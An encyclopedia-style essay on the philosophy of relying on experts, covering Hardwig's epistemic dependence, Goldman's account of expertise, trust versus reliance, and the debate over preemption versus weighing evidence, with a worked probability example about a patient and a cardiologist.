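# Relying on experts and automated systems whose answers one cannot check

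## What does it mean to depend on an expert, and can anyone avoid it?

Epistemic dependence is believing something because someone else has reasons for it that the believer lacks. A patient who takes a heart drug because a cardiologist prescribed it depends on the cardiologist in this way. So does a physicist who builds on a number that another laboratory measured. Often the dependent person could not judge the reasons even if someone spelled them out. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) traces the problem to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The problem has grown as knowledge has become more specialised and, lately, as computer programs have begun to answer questions on almost any subject.

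This section uses two terms from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief. *Testimony* means telling someone that something is so, as a source of belief for the hearer. It need not happen in court; Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, counts affirming, reporting, describing and insisting as testimony. *Warrant* is whatever makes a belief, or reliance on a source, reasonable and not merely lucky, so a correct guess has none. A warranted belief can still be false, as when someone believes a careful friend who happens to be mistaken.

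### Hardwig's formula

Much of the modern discussion goes back to the American philosopher John Hardwig. Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* with things he believes without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat comes from premature ventricular contractions. He can imagine getting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

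Let *p* stand for some claim, A for a person who has evidence for it and B for a person who has none. Hardwig describes B's position with a formula: B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe that *p*. The formula covers humble cases. A garage attendant who checks the oil and reports that it is fine has reasons that the driver lacks, and nobody would call him an expert. Expertise comes in when A's reasons come from long and systematic inquiry, and then B, whom Hardwig calls the layman, may lack a good deal more than the facts:

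- B has not carried out the inquiry that would supply the evidence.
- B is not competent to carry it out, and perhaps could never become so.
- B cannot assess the merits of the evidence that A's inquiry produced.
- B may not even understand that evidence, or how it supports *p*.

Hardwig thinks he could follow a study of how mass media affect voters, but he does not know enough about research methods to say whether it is a good one. He cannot read the books on relativity at all, and after a losing struggle with first-year calculus he doubts that any amount of effort would change this. He also borrows an example from Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch, who imagine a layman free to use an observatory. The layman would probably break the instruments. If he did manage an observation and it contradicted the astronomers, he could rightly assume that he had made a mistake.

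Hardwig holds that B's belief is rational even when B lacks all four. He argues that people in any complex culture know far more between them than one person could know alone. If nobody could rationally believe something without having the evidence for it, most beliefs in such a culture would be irrational, and they would become more so as the culture learned more. A sceptic could accept that result, but few people would want to. According to Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, most philosophers agree that testimony is an important source of knowledge and argue over how and when people learn from it.

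### Is an expert's word evidence?

Oddly, Hardwig claims that B's reasons, though good, are not evidence for *p*. By evidence he means anything that counts toward establishing that *p* is true, including sound arguments. B's evidence is about A, namely that A did the work and knows what he is talking about. Hardwig gives two arguments for this distinction. First, the case for *p* does not get stronger when B finds out that A has a case. Second, a chain of people who each cite the next must end with someone who holds the evidence itself, or the chain supports nothing.

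Hardwig argues in a footnote that a good reason to trust an expert is not evidence for what the expert says. Yet if a cardiologist with a long record of correct diagnoses tells a patient that his irregular heartbeat is harmless, the patient has more reason to think so than he had before, and that reason seems to be evidence. Hardwig responds with a case in which B believes a claim, *p*, only because he trusts an expert, A, while a second expert, C, has evidence against *p*. Evidence for a claim ought to weigh against evidence for its denial, but A's findings are what weigh against C's, and B's confidence in A adds nothing to them. Hardwig also thinks one could construct cases in which B has good reason to believe that A has good reasons for *p*, although no evidence for *p* exists anywhere.

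Neither answer seems decisive. The constructed cases would show only that B's evidence can mislead, and misleading evidence is still evidence. A planted fingerprint, for example, counts against an innocent man until someone discovers that it was planted. The example of the rival experts is better. It is convincing if "evidence" means the shared information a field uses to decide a question, because adding B's trust to A's data would count the same data twice, but less so if "evidence" means whatever ought to change a particular person's mind, since A's word clearly ought to change B's. Hardwig says that B's reasons depend logically on A's whichever way the word is used, and most of the rest of his argument requires only that claim.

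### Could one think everything through for oneself?

A talented person could perhaps escape dependence on any given expert by learning the field and judging the expert's claims directly. But nobody can do this for every expert, because learning each field takes years and everyone believes more than they could ever become informed about. Hardwig connects the advice to learn the field for oneself with Kant's maxim that one should think for oneself, and with Descartes' method of doubting whatever one has not established. He calls it a romantic ideal. A person who tried to follow it in every field would end up with beliefs that are "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational".

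Checking up on an expert does not make a layman independent either. He may catch an obvious quack by asking shrewd questions, but to confirm a suspicion that his doctor is incompetent, he would generally have to know what doctors know. He can ask other doctors, and may even be able to rank experts that way. But then he has reasons to think that a second doctor has reasons to think that the first has reasons for his opinion, so he relies on two people instead of one.

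Hardwig concludes that a layperson ought not to make up his own mind on matters where he has good reason to believe that expert opinion exists. He may raise objections, and one of them may turn out to be devastating, but only people with the expert's training can tell whether it is. He may have to accept that an objection is bad even though it still looks good to him. A patient who hears conflicting medical opinions should not diagnose himself, even after reading a little about his condition.

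Hardwig's argument assumes that even a mediocre expert does better than a layman. He defends this assumption only for questions that require sustained inquiry and that such inquiry can answer. If people in some field study for decades and predict no better than anyone else, his argument gives a layman no reason to defer to them.

Hardwig also allows exceptions. The layman may refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, will not admit a mistake for fear of losing his standing, or is covering for colleagues or giving in to pressure from them. Hardwig points out that such objections to the speaker, which philosophers usually count as fallacies, matter much more coming from a layman than from a peer. A biased physicist does little harm among physicists because they can test his arguments, but a layman can only accept or reject the conclusion, so he relies partly on the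 physicist's honesty. Such faults are also among the few things about an expert that someone without training has some chance of judging.

Deferring to experts does not always work. If the best experts disagree, the layman must suspend belief or settle the matter on a basis that Hardwig admits is not rational. If he cannot find out who the experts are, he has nobody to defer to. And he can do everything right and still believe something false, because he met a convincing fraud or because the best experts of the day were wrong.

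### The paper with ninety-nine authors

Hardwig's main example is meant to show that experts, like laypeople, depend on others. It is an article on charmed particles in *Physical Review Letters*, three and a half pages long with 99 authors. Charmed particles are very short-lived and contain a kind of quark called charm. William Bugg, one of the co-authors, explained to Hardwig how the team did the work.

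The experiment belonged to a series that cost perhaps $10 million. Building the equipment and improving the Stanford Linear Accelerator took about 50 person-years. Some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. To analyze it, the team split into five geographic groups and looked through more than two million pictures. They measured 300,000 interesting events and isolated 47 that involved charm. The West Coast group handled about a third of the data, which took its 40 physicists and technicians about 60 person-years. If the other groups worked at the same pace, the experiment took about 280 person-years, or seven full careers.

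Nobody could have lived long enough to do this alone, and there would have been no point in trying. Bugg expected another group to find a considerably better technique within three years, and the article to be of no general interest within five. No single author had all the necessary knowledge, either. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in their own article. The few people closest to the data drafted it, and the others then met to argue over the analysis and the presentation. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither kind of physicist could have designed and built the machines.

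Hardwig grants that the example is extreme, though less so than it looks. Of 42 articles on particles and fields that the same journal published in three months of 1983, only five had a single author. Ordinary scholarship involves the same dependence in a milder form, since most footnotes that cite other work are appeals to authority. Hardwig thinks fraud horrifies scientists partly because it reminds them how much of their own work rests on results they never checked.

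He reduces the pattern to a chain of five people. A knows a fact *m*, and B knows a fact *n*. C takes *m* on A's word and knows for himself that *m* implies *o*. D takes *n* from B and *o* from C, and knows that *n* and *o* together imply *p*. E hears *p* from D. In a physics experiment, *m* might be the resolution of a camera, *n* the energy of a beam, *o* the claim that certain short tracks in the pictures are real decays, and *p* the lifetime of a particle. Suppose there is no other way to find out *p*, and nobody in the chain has checked anyone else's part. D has then drawn a sound conclusion from premises for which he has no evidence, and E has neither the evidence nor the reasoning.

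Hardwig observes that a sufficiently courageous philosopher might say that nobody knows that *p*, but this would mean denying that most cooperative science ever yields knowledge. Otherwise, there are two options. One is to say that D and E do know that *p*, which means a person can know something "vicariously", without the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it. On this view, someone who has checked a physicist's credentials might know that a quark is a fundamental particle while having no idea what a quark is. The other is to say that the community of A, B, C, D and E knows that *p* although none of its members does, so D may say "we know" but not "I know".

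Hardwig lets the reader choose between the accounts of knowledge, but remarks that the communal one may be easier to accept because it keeps the old link between knowing something and having evidence for it. That account is less useful to E, who may have to decide whether to act on *p*. Learning that a community knows *p* does not tell him whether it is reasonable for him to accept it. To judge that, he needs Hardwig's earlier argument about having good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons, which holds whichever account of knowledge one prefers.

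### Experts, reputed experts and novices

Hardwig does not strictly define an expert, and he does not require an expert's beliefs to be true. If the definition required this, he argues, even experts often could not tell who qualified. It is easier to tell who has carried out sustained and relevant inquiry. Such a person is less likely to be wrong than an outsider, and their errors are likely to be smaller.

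Goldman, by contrast, defines an expert in a field as someone who has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about it than the great majority of people, and who has the skill to find true answers to new questions. He also requires a minimum number of true beliefs, because someone who avoids a few common errors where nearly everybody is badly mistaken is still not an expert. He admits that this minimum is vague. He allows a weaker sense of "expert" for someone who knows the evidence and the state of the debate thoroughly but draws largely wrong conclusions. He uses "reputational expert" for someone who is widely believed to be an expert, rightly or not.

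Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, objects that true beliefs are not enough to make someone an expert, since a reader of popular cosmology may pick up a great many and remain a layperson. She would also require deeper understanding and the ability to form justified beliefs in the field without relying entirely on another expert's word, as a pathologist must be able to examine tissue for herself. Goldman's requirement of skill with new questions already covers some of this, so the two views are closer than they first appear. Without the word "entirely", Fileva's requirement would exclude nearly all of the 99 physicists.

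Here, an expert is someone who has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to answer new questions in it. This is close to Goldman's definition, and it distinguishes being right from having done the work, whereas Hardwig's usage allows the two to be confused. The drawback of this definition is that a newcomer cannot see directly who meets it, only who has a reputation for expertise.

A novice in a field, in Goldman's sense, is a person who cannot use their own opinions to judge claims in it, because they have none or do not trust the ones they have. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who was not at the scene of the crime and must decide between two eyewitnesses. Scientists who assess each other, by contrast, can start from their own views of the subject and see who agrees with them. A person can be an expert in one field and a novice in another. Bugg, for example, was an expert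 on detecting charmed particles but, by Hardwig's account, could not have revised the theory of them.

### Taking people at their word

Hardwig's formula requires B to have good reasons for relying on A, but philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs any. In Graham's example, a stranger mentions that she grew up in Spokane, and you have no particular reason to trust or distrust her. One view, which goes back to David Hume, is that you should suspend belief until you have positive reasons to think her reliable. Another, which goes back to Thomas Reid, is that you may believe her unless you have a reason not to. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley defended versions of this second view in the 1990s, and Burge argued that the entitlement to believe does not rest on experience of how often people tell the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*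 describes the main problem with each view. If hearers need positive reasons, and those reasons may not come from testimony, then small children cannot reasonably believe their parents, and a traveller cannot reasonably follow a stranger's directions to a hotel. If hearers need none, it seems reasonable for them to believe an anonymous blogger they know nothing about. Some philosophers therefore require positive reasons only from adults, or require only weak reasons but also require that the speaker actually be reliable.

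The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hardwig among those who reject the demand for positive reasons, meaning reasons that don't rest on other people's word. This is consistent with his formula, because Hardwig's layman gets many of his reasons from what other people tell him, for example by asking one doctor about another.

The dispute may matter less for reliance on experts than one would expect. Goldman imagines a passer-by who utters a sophisticated mathematical proposition. Whatever right a hearer has to believe it at first, it matters a great deal whether the speaker turns out to be a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. A default right to believe each expert also does not help when two experts contradict each other, since nobody can reasonably believe both. Goldman complains that Hardwig neglects the reasons a novice can have for trusting an expert. This is a little unfair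 to the 1985 formula, which credits the novice with exactly such reasons. It is a fairer criticism of Hardwig's 1991 paper, which describes trust in experts as at least partly blind. The two differ over how far a novice can collect those reasons personally. Goldman is more hopeful, and thinks a novice can learn something from watching two experts argue.

### "Expert systems"

The phrase "expert system" has two established meanings that are easy to confuse. In computing, it means a kind of program, prominent in the 1970s and 1980s, that applies a large set of if-then rules its builders drew from human specialists. "Automated system" is a safer term for the wider class of programs that give answers or recommendations, from rule-based programs to today's language models.

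Giddens, in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), uses "expert systems" to mean the systems of technical and professional knowledge that organise the surroundings people live in. In this sociological sense, an expert system need not involve a computer. Giddens walks upstairs in his house without fear, although he knows very little about how the architect and the builder worked and knows that the structure could in principle collapse. When he drives, he relies in the same way on the people who designed the car, the junctions and the traffic lights, none of whom he will meet. Most people consult a lawyer or a doctor only now and then, but they depend on this kind of expertise all day. Giddens says he puts his faith less in the builders than in the knowledge they apply, which he usually cannot check. He thinks this faith has some grounds, because people have found that stairs generally hold,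 and public bodies license machines and oversee aircraft makers.

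## Does justified deference require trust, or only reliability?

Suppose a cardiologist tells a patient that his irregular heartbeat is harmless. He cannot read the tracing on her desk, and he believes the diagnosis because she gave it. Adopting an answer because a particular source gave it is *deference*. Under Hardwig's formula, the patient needs good reasons to think she has good reasons, but the formula leaves open what his reasons must be about. Perhaps it is enough that cardiologists like her are usually right, or perhaps he must also trust her the way one trusts a friend but not a thermometer.

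A patient's belief in his cardiologist's verdict could go wrong in several ways. The cardiologist might be lying to him. She might be honest but bad at reading tracings. She might also have picked up another patient's tracing by mistake and reached a verdict that happens to be true of him too.

### Why character matters to Hardwig

Hardwig's "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991) asks what an expert must be like for other people to learn from her. According to Kappel's summary in *Believing on Trust* (2014), Hardwig answers that she must report her beliefs truthfully, competently and conscientiously. A cardiologist who is skilled at reading heart tracings is no use to a patient if she lies about his or only glances at it, so what he can learn from her depends partly on her character. Hardwig thinks that researchers, too, cannot avoid trusting one another's character as well as one another's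 skill.

Professions punish dishonesty, so the patient might be able to count on the cardiologist to be honest out of self-interest. Hardwig doubts that self-interest is enough in science, because fraud is discovered too rarely, the same people do not deal with each other often enough for the threat of a bad reputation to deter them, and specialists in one field cannot check the work of specialists in another.

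Hardwig also describes the resulting knowledge as partly blind. He proposes that if one person has good reason to believe that another has good reasons for a claim, then the first person has good reasons for it too, and he adds a parallel principle for knowledge. By these principles, the patient can know that his heart is fine, even though this knowledge rests partly on a tracing he cannot read and studies he has never heard of. As with the 99 physicists, Hardwig defends the principles by arguing that the alternatives, such as denying that anyone knows the results of cooperative science, are worse.

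Kappel finds this defence puzzling, because the principle about knowledge hardly needs it. The principle follows from two assumptions that most philosophers accept. Nobody can know something false, and anyone who knows one thing, and knows that it implies another, also knows the other. So if the patient knows that the cardiologist knows his heartbeat is harmless, he can work out that it is harmless. Kappel also notes that trust plays no part in this reasoning. The patient relies on knowing what the cardiologist knows, and once he knows that, he has little need to trust her.

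Kappel thinks Hardwig is really concerned with a different situation, in which nobody has enough evidence that the others did their part properly, though nobody has evidence that they didn't. Most patients are in roughly this position, since they have seen the doctor's certificate but have not watched her work. "Blind" can therefore mean lacking evidence for a claim or lacking evidence about the person making it, and Hardwig's argument tends not to distinguish the two. A patient who has not seen the medical evidence may still have excellent evidence about the doctor, and then his ignorance of cardiology does little harm. If he has hardly any evidence about the doctor either, it is much less clear why he should believe her.

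### Trusting someone and merely relying on her

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust from mere reliance, and most later writers start from that distinction. According to Baier, to trust someone is to depend on their good will, which gives them an opportunity to do harm that one does not expect them to take. Kant's neighbours, who are said to have set their clocks by his daily walk, relied only on his habits. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, much less betrayed them. People can also go on relying after they stop trusting. Shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food at the local shop may still have to buy there, and may count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners.

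The patient could likewise believe his cardiologist only because he thinks she fears a lawsuit. Dormandy's (2020) *Introduction*, a survey of philosophical work on trust, gives the similar example of a witness who testifies to reduce her own sentence. Her hearers may have good reason to believe her, but they are relying on her self-interest.

Baier adds that people who trust someone with a thing they care about usually also give that person some discretion over how to look after it. This discretion has limits, and a babysitter who paints the nursery purple oversteps them even if she means well. A patient gives his doctor a great deal of discretion because he does not know which tests a careful doctor would order or which irregularities on a tracing need a second look. He could not specify what he wants her to do in enough detail to hold her to it.

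Good will may be the wrong thing to ask of a cardiologist, though, since she may be indifferent to a patient and still do her job scrupulously. Katherine Hawley's account, which Dormandy discusses, replaces good will with commitment. On this account, trusting someone means believing she has a commitment to do something and relying on her to do it. This explains why most people neither trust nor distrust their colleagues to buy them champagne, since the colleagues never committed to doing so. It also fits the cardiologist's case better, because she took on the task of giving an accurate diagnosis. If she misdiagnoses a patient through carelessness, he can reasonably feel let down, whatever she felt about him.

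None of this shows that the patient must trust his cardiologist in order to have good grounds for believing her diagnosis. Suppose he dislikes her and suspects that she would cut corners if she could, but knows that a second cardiologist rereads all her tracings and rarely finds a mistake. He seems to have at least as much reason to accept the diagnosis as a patient who trusts her but knows nothing about her record.

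Trust can also be reasonable without making the trusted person's word any more likely to be true. Dormandy imagines someone hanging from a cliff who trusts her bitterest enemy to pull her up, because otherwise she will fall. Similarly, a sick man might believe an optimistic prognosis because believing it improves his chances of recovery. This may be sensible, but it gives him no evidence that the prognosis was accurate when the doctor made it.

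### Could experts do without trust?

Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, argues against Hardwig that scientists do not need to trust each other. He uses "trust" and "rely" differently from Baier. For him, trusting a colleague means being ready to believe and act on the assumption that she has good reasons for what she reports, while relying on her means assuming only that she is able to have good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager, for example, puts his best hitters in the line-up but would be foolish to expect a hit each time, since even they miss more often than they hit. A lost hiker may follow directions from someone who admits to being unsure, then ask again when he meets another person. Machery thinks scientists can cooperate through this kind of reliance, provided they choose their collaborators by genuine signs of competence and intention.

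Machery limits his argument to scientists. If the patient relied on the cardiologist in the way he describes, the patient would treat the diagnosis as something that may well be right and perhaps seek a second opinion. This is often wise, but it is not deference, because the patient has not yet adopted the cardiologist's answer. It is also less useful to someone who cannot keep inquiring. A scientist can accept a collaborator's result tentatively and see whether later work confirms it, while a patient may have to decide this week whether to stop taking a drug.

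Machery's proposal also involves character, because whether someone is trying to report on the basis of good reasons depends on her intentions. Machery discusses a senior scientist who stopped reviewing a postdoctoral researcher's original data after his exciting early results, and later found out that the researcher had been making data up. Machery advises her to keep working with people but to rely on them because of real indicators of honesty and skill. The advice is sound, but a good fabricator imitates those indicators, and Hardwig complained that they are hard to come by across specialties. Machery makes a good case that scientists can work together without assuming that their colleagues are right, but they still have to assume that their colleagues are not cheating.

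### The speaker's guarantee

According to the *assurance view*, the accounts so far miss what is special about telling, which is that the speaker takes responsibility for the truth of what she says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with another example from Kant. A man who has no plan to leave packs a suitcase in front of someone. He has deliberately planted misleading evidence, but he has not asked the onlooker to take his word for anything. Similarly, the patient might see the cardiologist glance at his tracing and cheerfully reach for the next file, and infer that nothing is wrong. If he is mistaken, she can fairly point out that she never said so. She could not say that if she had told him his heart was fine.

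Richard Moran treats this as a guarantee from speaker to hearer, and holds that the guarantee is what gives the hearer a reason to believe. Edward Hinchman puts more weight on the hearer's trust and the speaker's response to it. Dormandy reports his example of a guest with a nut allergy who asks what is in a bowl of snacks. The person who answers ought to be surer than she would need to be if the guest had no allergy. Likewise, if the patient has mentioned that he flies passenger jets, the cardiologist should check more carefully before she reassures him. A stranger in the corridor with similar symptoms might overhear her reassurance, but she has not tailored it to his needs or promised him anything.

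But anyone can issue a guarantee. Paul Faulkner objects to Moran that the hearer cannot tell whether the guarantee is deceitful, and a lying cardiologist sounds just as responsible as an honest one. Dormandy suggests that the speaker puts her reputation in the hearer's hands, much as a visitor leaves a driving licence as security for a museum headset, and he can damage it if she lets him down. This helps only if the speaker stands to lose something. A cardiologist with a full waiting list may not care what one patient says about her, and a patient who cannot check the diagnosis may never learn that he has grounds for complaint. If the patient does have reason to think that she fears for her reputation, he already has ordinary evidence that she will be careful, and the guarantee seems to add little.

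Faulkner's own proposal starts from the patient's trust. Openly trusting a person can give her a reason to tell the truth, which makes her more likely to do so, and the trust can therefore count as evidence for what she says. Hinchman, in *Can Trust itself ground a Reason?*, accepts that trust can give the speaker such a reason but denies that it thereby gives the hearer evidence. His worry, as Dormandy explains it, is that hearers could then create their own justification simply by trusting. In his version, trust matters because it tends to elicit knowledgeable answers. That may well happen in a consulting room, where a doctor who sees that a patient depends on her may take more care. But the patient's trust cannot improve a reading that she finished before she met him. Hinchman's version also makes the patient's warrant depend on how regularly trust has this effect, which brings the assurance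 view much closer to one based on reliability.

Wallbank and Reisner's *Trust, Testimony, and Reasons for Belief* distinguishes trust based on evidence from an optimism about someone's good nature that arises whatever the evidence is. If the patient trusts the cardiologist because of her record, the record, rather than his trust, seems to justify his deference. If he is simply optimistic about her, it is hard to see why that should give him a reason to believe what she says about his heart.

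### Dependability and its limits

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot describe that process. Kappel builds on this idea and defines trust in a source as a disposition to believe it without first reasoning to the conclusion that it is dependable. This disposition can yield knowledge if it is discriminating and responds to contrary evidence. The patient must not be disposed to believe just anybody in a white coat, and he must be disposed to stop believing the cardiologist if he learns that the hospital has suspended her. Good will and promises matter in this account only as things that may make a source dependable.

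For reliabilists, an honest but incompetent cardiologist's word is poor grounds for belief because she is so often wrong. This is harder to explain on an account that puts trust first, since she means well and stands behind what she says. She may not have betrayed a patient who relied on her, unless she should have known her limits. The assurance view therefore has to require competence as well as sincerity, and competence here means being right often enough.

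Liars are usually unreliable too, so deferring to an ordinary liar is unjustified on both views. The views differ on a case that Dormandy mentions in a note, in which a speaker intends to lie but has a mental quirk that makes her tell the truth whenever she tries to lie. If the cardiologist had this quirk and the patient knew about it, he could use her statements as he would use a thermometer that always reads ten degrees low. He would learn the truth from her without believing *her*. If he did not know about the quirk, she would have betrayed him even though what she told him was true. Even a reliabilist should hesitate to say that he then has knowledge, because a patient who takes liars at their word does not distinguish reliable speakers from unreliable ones, even if his belief is true this time.

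In the case of the swapped tracing, the cardiologist is sincere and skilled, and the patient was reasonable to rely on her. Yet his belief is true only by luck, and few philosophers would say that he knows it. Reliabilists have to decide which process produced the belief. It can be described as a cardiologist reading a tracing, which usually gives the right answer about the patient, or as a cardiologist reading the wrong person's tracing, which doesn't. There is no agreed rule for choosing between these descriptions. The case suggests that the patient's position depends on more than the cardiologist. A hospital that checks names against tracings protects him from this kind of luck, though he will probably never meet the person who does the checking.

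### Trust in institutions

Patients seldom choose a cardiologist because they know her. They go to a hospital and assume that medical schools, licensing boards and laboratories have done their work. Giddens relies in the same way on people he has never met, who designed and built his staircase. He classes expert systems as "abstract systems" and distinguishes faceless faith in them from the trust that grows between people who meet. The two come together at what he calls access points, such as the doctor's consulting room, where a member of the public deals with someone who represents the system.

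Giddens observes that representatives of expert systems work at looking trustworthy. Air crew, for example, cultivate a calm and casual manner that probably reassures passengers as much as any statistics about flight safety. Professionals also keep much of their work out of sight, and Giddens remarks that patients might trust medical staff less if they knew all the mistakes made on wards and in operating theatres. An encounter with a professional can turn someone against the whole profession or sustain their confidence in work that outsiders don't see.

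This is a persuasive description of how people come to trust, but it gives less reassurance that they are right to. Patients meet the part of medicine that is best prepared to meet them, and a kind manner there is little evidence that the laboratory labels its samples properly. Prijic Samarzija argues that justified trust needs evidence of an informant's moral and intellectual character, and a short consultation provides only a little of that.

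Much of what Giddens calls trust would count only as reliance for Baier. For instance, Giddens has faith in the knowledge that builders apply, but knowledge cannot betray anyone. A hospital is harder to classify. It has no feelings towards its patients, so Baier's test of good will fits it badly. But it does make commitments, such as to check its doctors' qualifications, and on Hawley's account patients can trust it to keep them.

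### What the patient is owed

If justified deference requires only reliability, a patient who gets a wrong diagnosis from an excellent cardiologist has had bad luck. He may want to know how often this happens, but he has no grounds in that account for blaming anyone. If she was also giving him an assurance, he can ask whether she took the care she had committed to, and she may owe him an explanation or an apology. The two positions are compatible, since her reliability seems to settle whether he was right to believe her, and her commitment settles what he can hold against her afterwards.

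Trust still matters somewhat to whether deference is justified, because conscientiousness is part of what makes people reliable when nobody is checking their work. If Hardwig is right that checks and penalties leave large gaps, many experts are reliable only because they would be ashamed not to be.

Some sources cannot take responsibility for what they report. An electrocardiograph gives no assurances, yet cardiologists routinely defer to its readings. Whether or not a machine could ever testify, there seems to be no reason why a dependable one should give weaker warrant than an equally dependable person. But conscience can keep a person careful between inspections, and a machine has none, so its dependability has to come entirely from the people who design, test and maintain it. Any complaint a patient has about a false reading is against those people.

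## Should a novice replace their own judgement with the expert's, or weigh the two together?

A patient can have good grounds for relying on his cardiologist and still disagree with her. Suppose she tells him that his irregular heartbeat is harmless. He thinks it is serious, because it began a week after he started some new tablets and it keeps him awake at night. He could set his own reasons aside and believe her because she is the cardiologist. Philosophers call this *preemption*, meaning that an authority's verdict replaces the novice's own reasons. On the *total evidence view*, he would instead treat her verdict as very strong evidence and weigh it together with the tablets, the bad nights and whatever else he knows.

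### The track-record argument

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski took the idea of preemption from Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher who used it to explain political authority. For Raz, an order from a legitimate authority replaces the reasons people would otherwise act on. The authority is normally legitimate because people act more in line with the reasons they already have when they obey it than when they decide for themselves. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, makes a parallel claim about belief. People should treat someone's belief as authoritative if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth and avoid error by believing what that person believes than by working it out themselves. She applies this to moral and religious beliefs, and thinks that even a satellite navigation system can qualify as an authority.

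Zagzebski's main argument comes from Raz's example of an investor, which Keren sets out in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*. The investor must decide whether to sell some shares. All he knows about a financial expert is that she gets such decisions right more often than he does. If he always follows her advice, he will be right as often as she is. If he gives his own judgement enough weight to overrule her now and then, he will do worse than she does in those cases, and so worse overall. Zagzebski thinks the same reasoning applies when the question is what to believe.

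Jennifer Lackey, a leading critic of preemption, regards experts as advisers whose word deserves a lot of weight, but never so much that the novice's own reasons stop counting. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, lists Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy among the other defenders of the total evidence view, and credits both with the objection that preemption separates people's beliefs from their own grounds for them.

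### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show how much the two views differ. Suppose that, before anyone gave an opinion, the patient's heartbeat was equally likely to be harmless or serious. The cardiologist is right about 90% of such questions and the patient about 60%, whichever answer is true. Their errors are independent, so he is no more likely to be wrong on the questions she gets wrong than on the others.

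She is nine times as likely to say "harmless" if that is true (90%) as if it is false (10%), so her verdict multiplies the odds on "harmless" by 9. His opinion multiplies the odds on "serious" by 60/40, or 1.5. The odds are therefore 9 to 1.5, or 6 to 1, in favour of her answer, which comes to about 86%. Had he agreed with her, the odds would have been 13.5 to 1, or about 93%. Over 100 questions of this kind, the results would on average be:

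| | Patient right | Patient wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist right | 54 | 36 |
| Cardiologist wrong | 6 | 4 |

Suppose a patient and his doctor judge the same 100 questions. They disagree on 42, and she is right about 36 of those. They agree on 58, and she is right about 54, so she is right 90% of the time overall. A patient who practises preemption, replacing his own judgement with hers, will be 90% confident in her answer whether or not he would have agreed with it. One who weighs the two together will be 86% confident when they disagree and 93% confident when they agree. Both patients accept the same answer every time and differ only in how confident they are. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, argue more generally that preemption is false given reasonable assumptions about reliability.

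The table also supports part of the track-record argument. If the patient overruled the cardiologist in a random third of their disagreements, he would be right about 80 questions instead of 90. But a patient who weighed the evidence correctly would never overrule her here, because the 9 for her answer always outweighs the 1.5 for his. The track-record argument is a good argument against weighing evidence badly, as Raz's investor does.

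Still, most people should probably replace their own judgement with the expert's. Worsnip explains in *Deference to Experts* that an ideal thinker might give their own assessment a little weight beside the expert's, but real people tend to overrate their own judgement and may do better to give it none. In the example, a patient who thought himself 95% reliable would overrule the cardiologist whenever they disagreed, and would be right only 60% of the time. If he ignored his own opinion, he would be right 90% of the time, and his confidence would be off by only three or four points. Worsnip adds that someone who is incompetent to judge the evidence, such as a layperson looking at raw climate data, makes a mistake by even trying. The arithmetic supports this for anyone whose opinion is right only half the time, because such an opinion multiplies the odds by one, which leaves them unchanged.

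### Is it enough that the expert is more likely to be right?

Keren, who accepts a form of preemption, thinks the investor is a poor model for a believer, because an investor who puts off the decision in effect keeps his shares, while someone deciding what to believe can suspend judgement. If the patient suspended judgement whenever he and the cardiologist disagreed, he would hold 4 false beliefs per 100 questions instead of 10, but also 36 fewer true ones.

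Zagzebski replies that the cardiologist can suspend judgement too, and that the patient should do the same when the cardiologist does. She grants that people who hate falsehood more than they love truth may reasonably withhold belief more often. Suppose a true belief earns one point and a false one loses some larger number. At 86%, believing the cardiologist is worthwhile only if a false belief loses less than six points, but at 90% the limit is nine. If the patient sets the loss at seven, he should believe the cardiologist under preemption and suspend judgement under the total evidence view. The cardiologist's own decision not to suspend judgement does not settle the matter for him if she made it without taking his opinion into account.

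Keren's other objection is more damaging. Ignorant Al knows that he will probably get a question wrong and that Sue, a second-year student, is slightly less likely to. He still isn't justified in adopting her belief, because she will probably be wrong too. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, gives a real example from an English murder trial, where a witness said he was "absolutely convinced" that a mark on the victim's window came from the defendant's ear. The judge told the jurors that they could convict on this evidence alone if they were sure it was correct. The Court of Appeal later ordered a retrial, and prosecutors dropped the charges after DNA from the mark turned out not to be the defendant's. The witness may well have known more about ear prints than the jurors did, but ear-printing was then too primitive a science for them to be sure that his confidence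 was justified. Ward concludes that courts should believe an expert only as far as their evidence about the expert supports, even if the expert is more confident than that.

Keren therefore bases preemption on the expert's reasons. A traffic law can give drivers a new reason to keep left, but a cardiologist cannot create a reason to think that a heart is healthy. She can only pass on the support of reasons she already has, so the patient must be justified in thinking that she has good ones, much as in Hardwig's formula. Keren also holds that trusting someone involves having a reason not to take certain precautions. Just as parents who fill the house with hidden cameras do not trust the babysitter, a patient who rechecks all the evidence just in case does not trust his doctor.

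### Has the expert already counted the novice's reasons?

A different defence of preemption relies on the idea of an *undercutting defeater*, which is information that makes a piece of evidence unusable without showing that the conclusion is false. If some objects look red and a colleague mentions that they are under a red lamp, their looking red is no longer evidence that they are red. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, argue that an expert's verdict affects a layperson's evidence in the same way, because the layperson has reason to think that the expert has already evaluated that evidence, and evaluated it better.

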